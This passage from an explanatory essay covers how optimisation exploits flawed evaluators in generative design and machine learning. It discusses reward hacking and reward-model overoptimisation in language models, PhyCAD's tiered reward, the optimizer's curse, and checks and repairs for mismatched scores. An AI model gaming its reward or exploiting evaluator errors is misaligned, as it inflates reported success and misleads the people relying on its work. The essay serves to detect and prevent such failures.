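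*PhyCAD* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also requires parts to be strong enough. Its evaluator runs the program, checks the part's size and main features, and then uses finite-element analysis to calculate how far the part bends and how much stress it carries. Bending, stress and mass must all stay within limits.

A flat reward would combine all these results without any order of priority, so a very light part that bends too far could outscore a heavier part that meets every limit. Cui and colleagues instead sort the attempts into four levels:

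- 0: the code produces no valid solid
- 1: the solid is valid, but its size or features are wrong
- 2: the geometry is right, but the simulation fails or the part breaks a physical limit
- 3: the part meets every requirement

The advantage of each attempt is

A = (level − average level of the group) + 0.25 × rank,

where the rank runs from −1 to 1 and compares the attempt only with others at the same level. The rank can contribute at most 0.25 either way, so an attempt always beats one from a lower level by at least 0.5. Take four attempts at levels 1, 2, 2 and 3, where one of the two at level 2 is closer to every limit. Their advantages are −1, 0.25, −0.25 and 1. The model still learns which of the two failures was nearer to success, but neither can overtake the part that works.

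The table compares the two kinds of reward for one small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 3,373 tasks that the training had not used.

| Training | Valid solid | Size within bounds | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 90.07% | 65.16% | 21.76% |
| Flat reward | 98.40% | 60.90% | 18.80% |
| Reward by level | 98.55% | 88.50% | 39.49% |

With the flat reward, the model produced more valid solids but fewer parts that met the requirements. This is consistent with the model making easy gains in place of hard ones, though Cui and colleagues don't report which parts of the reward rose. With the reward by level, the share of fully acceptable parts nearly doubled.

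The same evaluator produced both the training reward and these results, so any shape that exploits an error in it would count as a success. The stress limit is one possible gap. It applies to the 99th percentile by volume, so a sharp corner could exceed it if the overstressed region made up less than 1 percent of the part. The loads are also artificial. A fixed rule picks the two ends that are farthest apart, holds one and pulls the other with 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. A bracket that passes this test could still fail in a machine that bends or twists it.

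## How to find and repair a mismatch

The longer a search runs, the more chances errors in the score have to decide the winner.

### Why harder search exposes errors

Suppose 100 designs are equally good and the evaluator adds a random error to each score. The errors average zero, but the top-scoring design has the largest positive error. If the errors follow a bell curve, its score is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, or about 3.9 with 10,000 designs. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of 10,000 scores nearly 8 points too high on average.

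Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, trace this effect, the optimizer's curse, to older work in statistics. Real designs differ in quality, so a winner is usually both better than average and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the split when quality and error both follow bell curves:

real share of the winner's lead = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

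If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's lead over the average design is real. Under these assumptions, a wider search still finds better designs, but their scores overstate how good they are. A wider search can make designs worse only if the errors are distributed differently, for example if they are rare but very large.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a surrogate can have a nearly perfect R², a standard measure of predictive accuracy, and still pick the worst candidate. Suppose the surrogate badly overrates one design in 1,000. A random test of 100 designs has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. A search through 1,000 designs has a 63 percent chance of including at least one overrated design, and a search through 10,000 almost certainly will include one.

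### Which proxies are safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in the opposite order from the true reward. Raising the score on an unhackable proxy can never lower the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms. Because it ignores the kitchen, it can score two sets equally when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

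The proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only on half of all days, earns 0.5 on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues' main result is that nearly every proxy is hackable in this way when all random policies are allowed. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, but a designer still has to find one.

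An image generator chooses its outputs at random, so it falls under the negative result. But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts any reversed pair, even one that no search would encounter, so a hackable proxy may do no harm in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a narrower guarantee that compares only two policies, the best one under the learned reward and a reference policy. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

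### How far to push a learned score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used language models to measure how far text can be optimised against a reward model before the reward model becomes unreliable. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised text against the smaller models and recorded the gold model's scores for that text.

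The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score was approximately

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n means generating n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.75 when n is about 22,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. In the *DualHeads* comparison of image generators, the penalty helped much more.

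Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory and their experiments, also with text, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K far beyond ln M gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, K grows roughly as ln n, so ten times as many comparisons justify searching through about ten times as many candidates.

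For images, the benefit of choosing from more samples levels off. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) generated pictures for 398 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and had a vision-language model pick the best. Two automatic judges passed 41.2 percent of single pictures, 58.8 percent of the best of 16 and 60.3 percent of the best of 32. For 75.6 percent of the prompts, at least one of the 16 pictures was correct, so the vision-language model often failed to pick a correct picture when there was one.

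Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, trained a surrogate model on 25,009 four-legged robot bodies and optimized new bodies by following its gradient. The best of 128 proposals had a true score of 0.293, while the best body in the training data scored 0.565, so the designer would have done better to use that existing body.

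### Six checks, starting with the cheapest

Before running a search, the designer should score a blank output, a trivial one, some known failures and a few good designs. If a bad output beats a good one, the search will probably find something like the bad one. This check takes minutes and would have caught the shallow dish and Krcah's motionless tower. It only covers failures that somebody can imagine, and nobody would have thought to include an upside-down pole.

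After a short first run, the designer should look at the top twenty or so outputs. Bentley describes asking researchers what their results looked like and being told that they had looked only at the metric. In his experience, the design that scores best is quite often a cheat, while one that scores terribly is occasionally "a bizarre stroke of genius". Some low scorers are therefore worth looking at too, because a good design with a poor score reveals an error in the metric that can't be found by looking only at the top scorers.

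During a long run, the designer should plot the training score against a second measure that isn't used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the second measure falls, the designer should keep the last version before the fall. Skalse and colleagues cite cases in which the true reward collapsed suddenly, so the designer should measure often. The second measure also needs different weaknesses from the training score. CLIP missed the extra faces that DreamFusion produced because it shared a weakness with the training score.

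The winners then need re-scoring with a more accurate but more demanding method. Ma and Zhao recommend auditing the whole selection process by repeatedly drawing a new pool of candidates, using the surrogate to pick a winner, and testing only that winner. If 60 winners in a row pass, the designer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of future winners will fail. Retraining the surrogate or changing the kind of candidates invalidates this result. In tests on neural-network designs and training settings, the results of 120-round audits had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with search performance, while the correlation for R² fell as low as 0.33.

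If the score comes from a small set of test cases, the second scoring should use new ones. Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the measured gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

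A search can also produce many good outputs that are nearly identical, as with the cartoon signboards. The designer should count how many of them share a layout and measure how far each is from the nearest known example. A large distance shows where the evaluator was trained on the fewest similar examples and where expensive tests are most useful, though it isn't a fault in itself.

The last check is to ask people to judge the outputs without telling them which system made each one. Bhatnagar's study shows why automatic judges are a poor substitute. People judged pictures from a generator trained by reinforcement learning correct 5.5 percentage points more often than pictures that an automatic picker had chosen as the best of 16 from the original model. The gap was 10.8 points when the judge was an object detector similar to the training reward. A vision-language judge similar to the picker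 found no gap, because it passed 34.7 percent of the picker's wrong choices but only 18.8 percent of the trained generator's wrong pictures. Human studies also have to be large enough. An earlier comparison on 80 prompts had a margin of error of about 7.5 points, too wide to detect a 5.5-point gap.

### Matching the repair to the cause

The table pairs each cause with a repair from one of the cases.

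| Cause | Repair | Case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective omits a requirement | Add a term or constraint | Floating solar panels | Someone has to notice the omission |
| The evaluator scores some outputs wrongly | Correct the evaluator | Eight-node elements for checkerboards | More computing or labelling |
| The design affects how precisely it is measured | Fix the settings in advance | SVG drawings one unit wide | Simple designs get more precision than they need |
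| The generator can express useless forms | Restrict what it can represent | Hexagonal elements | Good designs outside the restriction disappear |
| The evaluator is unreliable on unfamiliar designs | Penalise unfamiliarity | NeuralFoil's confidence limit | Good unusual designs lose too |
| Nobody has found or fixed the cause | Stop early | Pictures tuned to file size | Real improvements are lost and the fault remains |

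Where possible, new constraints should describe what a design does. A rule that tables need four legs would have prevented some failures but also excluded Bentley's table with a small heavy base. Even a well-written constraint can send the search to another loophole, as the stubby aircraft showed, so the checks have to start again after each repair.

A learned evaluator is harder to correct than a formula because nobody can list its errors. *NormGuard* (2026) describes several attempts to correct evaluators for image generators, including larger reward models, rewards based on comparing pairs of pictures, and detectors that reward photorealism.

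Restricting the representation can save a lot of searching. Bentley describes a project at the software company Autodesk that trained a neural network to represent only designs that meet the constraints. The disadvantage is that every result looks like the representation. His example is Mutator, an evolutionary art program by William Latham and Stephen Todd. Anyone could use it to breed new forms, but the forms always looked like Latham's art because the program contained his rules for making shapes.

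Penalising unfamiliar designs is useful when the designer has only past data and cannot run new tests. Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, call surrogate exploitation "objective hacking". Trabucco and colleagues' remedy is a conservative objective model, a surrogate trained to give low scores to the designs most likely to fool it. Training minimises

½ × average of (f̂(x) − y)² + α × [average f̂(x′) − average f̂(x)].

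x is a known design, y is its measured score and f̂ is the surrogate's prediction. The first term trains the surrogate for accuracy, as usual. To make each x′, the program starts from a known design and takes 50 steps in whatever direction raises the prediction. The second term lowers the predictions for these altered designs. It also raises the predictions for known designs, so that the surrogate doesn't underestimate everything. The search then starts from the best known design and takes 50 steps in the same way, which keeps it in the region where the surrogate was trained to give conservative predictions.

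The weight α sets the amount of caution. If it is too small, the surrogate still overrates strange designs, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the known ones. Suppose the best known design scores 70, and an ordinary surrogate predicts 95 for a strange design that is really worth 40. Lowering the prediction to 60 prevents a bad choice. But the same caution might lower the prediction for a second strange design to 60 when it is really worth 90, and the designer would never find out.

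Trabucco and colleagues' method got the best or nearly the best results on four of seven tasks and always improved on the best known design. Its mathematical guarantee covers the average prediction for designs the search reaches, so a single design can still be overrated. *Diversity By Design* (2025) instead adds variety to the objective by matching the distribution of its designs to a target.

Stopping training early is a good emergency measure because it requires no diagnosis. Ba and colleagues object that it stops the run before the collapse but leaves the cause in place, so the next run will have the same problem.

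### Goals that change during the work

All these repairs assume that designers can say what they want, at least after seeing what they don't want. Davis (2020), an architecture researcher, disputed this in *Generative Design is Doomed to Fail*. He argued that programs measure what is easy to calculate. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, researchers scored buildings by walking times between rooms, which he considers not particularly important. He also argued that architects revise their goals as they draw, while generative design assumes that they set goals first, then generate options and choose one. If those goals change, they must start again or abandon the program and edit by hand.

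Bill Allen, who runs the design technology company EvolveLAB, replied in *Is Generative Design Doomed to Fail?* that designers can generate options, examine them, revise the goals and repeat. He recommends using generative design for narrow, measurable problems and letting designers override the results. One of his examples is walking distance, which Davis dismissed as a measure for buildings in general but which is valuable to a hospital, because shorter routes get nurses to patients faster.

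Allen's reply deals well with changing goals, provided runs are easy to repeat. It doesn't solve the problem of qualities that nobody can measure, and he partly concedes Davis's point by advising narrow targets. Davis also accepted, in a reply to a mechanical engineer, that the method could work where the constraints are known and performance is easy to define. In 2023 he added that generative design was not doomed after all, though he still doubted there was enough data to train a general model for architecture.

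Bentley, who had steered his car design away from rabbit ears, likewise wants designers to be able to change or fix any part of a design at any stage. He also warns against giving them hundreds of options, and prefers a few that would all work.

If a designer keeps revising the objective between runs until the held-out score looks good, that score becomes part of the search and will also be too high. At least one test should therefore stay unused until the end.

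### An invented brief for a chair

A company wants the lightest possible wooden dining chair, so the objective is to minimize mass. The only constraint is that a point 45 cm above the floor must sink less than 2 mm under a load of 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100 kg person. The simulator clamps the bottom of the chair to the floor.

Before the search, the designer scores an existing chair, a blank output and a wooden post 4 cm square. The chair passes at 4.5 kg. The blank output has nothing in it to move, so the program records zero movement and a perfect mass of zero. The post sinks only about 0.03 mm under the load and weighs 0.43 kg, about a tenth of the chair's mass, so it scores better than the chair. The designer then makes the program reject empty designs, requires a seat 40 cm square, removes the clamp so that chairs can tip over, and tests the load at each edge of the seat.

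After a short run, the top twenty designs are all stools with a large hole in the seat. Nobody had asked for a backrest, and the program had measured only the outer edges of the seat. Both faults are obvious in the pictures, so the designer adds a requirement for a backrest and has the program measure the area that the seat covers.

The next search uses a surrogate to screen 10,000 designs. Its predictions of movement have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm. Among 10,000 equally stiff designs, the one with the lowest prediction would sink about 1.2 mm further than predicted. If its predicted movement were 1.5 mm, that chair would sink 2.7 mm and fail. The designer runs the full simulation on the twenty best chairs and discards those that break the limit.

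As a held-out test, the designer has been measuring how far the backrest bends when someone leans on it. It bends about 10 mm in chairs weighing 3.4 kg or more, but 40 mm in the lightest ones. The designer adds a limit on this bending and uses a sideways push as the new held-out test.

Seventeen of the twenty best chairs now have the same four splayed legs. Another is a single bent sheet of plywood, unlike any chair in the surrogate's training data. A conservative surrogate might have rejected it, but it passes the full simulation, so the designer builds it along with two of the ordinary chairs.

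Twelve people eat a meal in each chair, and several complain that the front edge of the plywood seat digs into their thighs. The designer can't write a formula for comfort but can require a rounded front edge. The client then sees the prototypes and asks for chairs that stack. The designer keeps the seat and backrest, writes a new requirement for the legs, and starts again by scoring the post.
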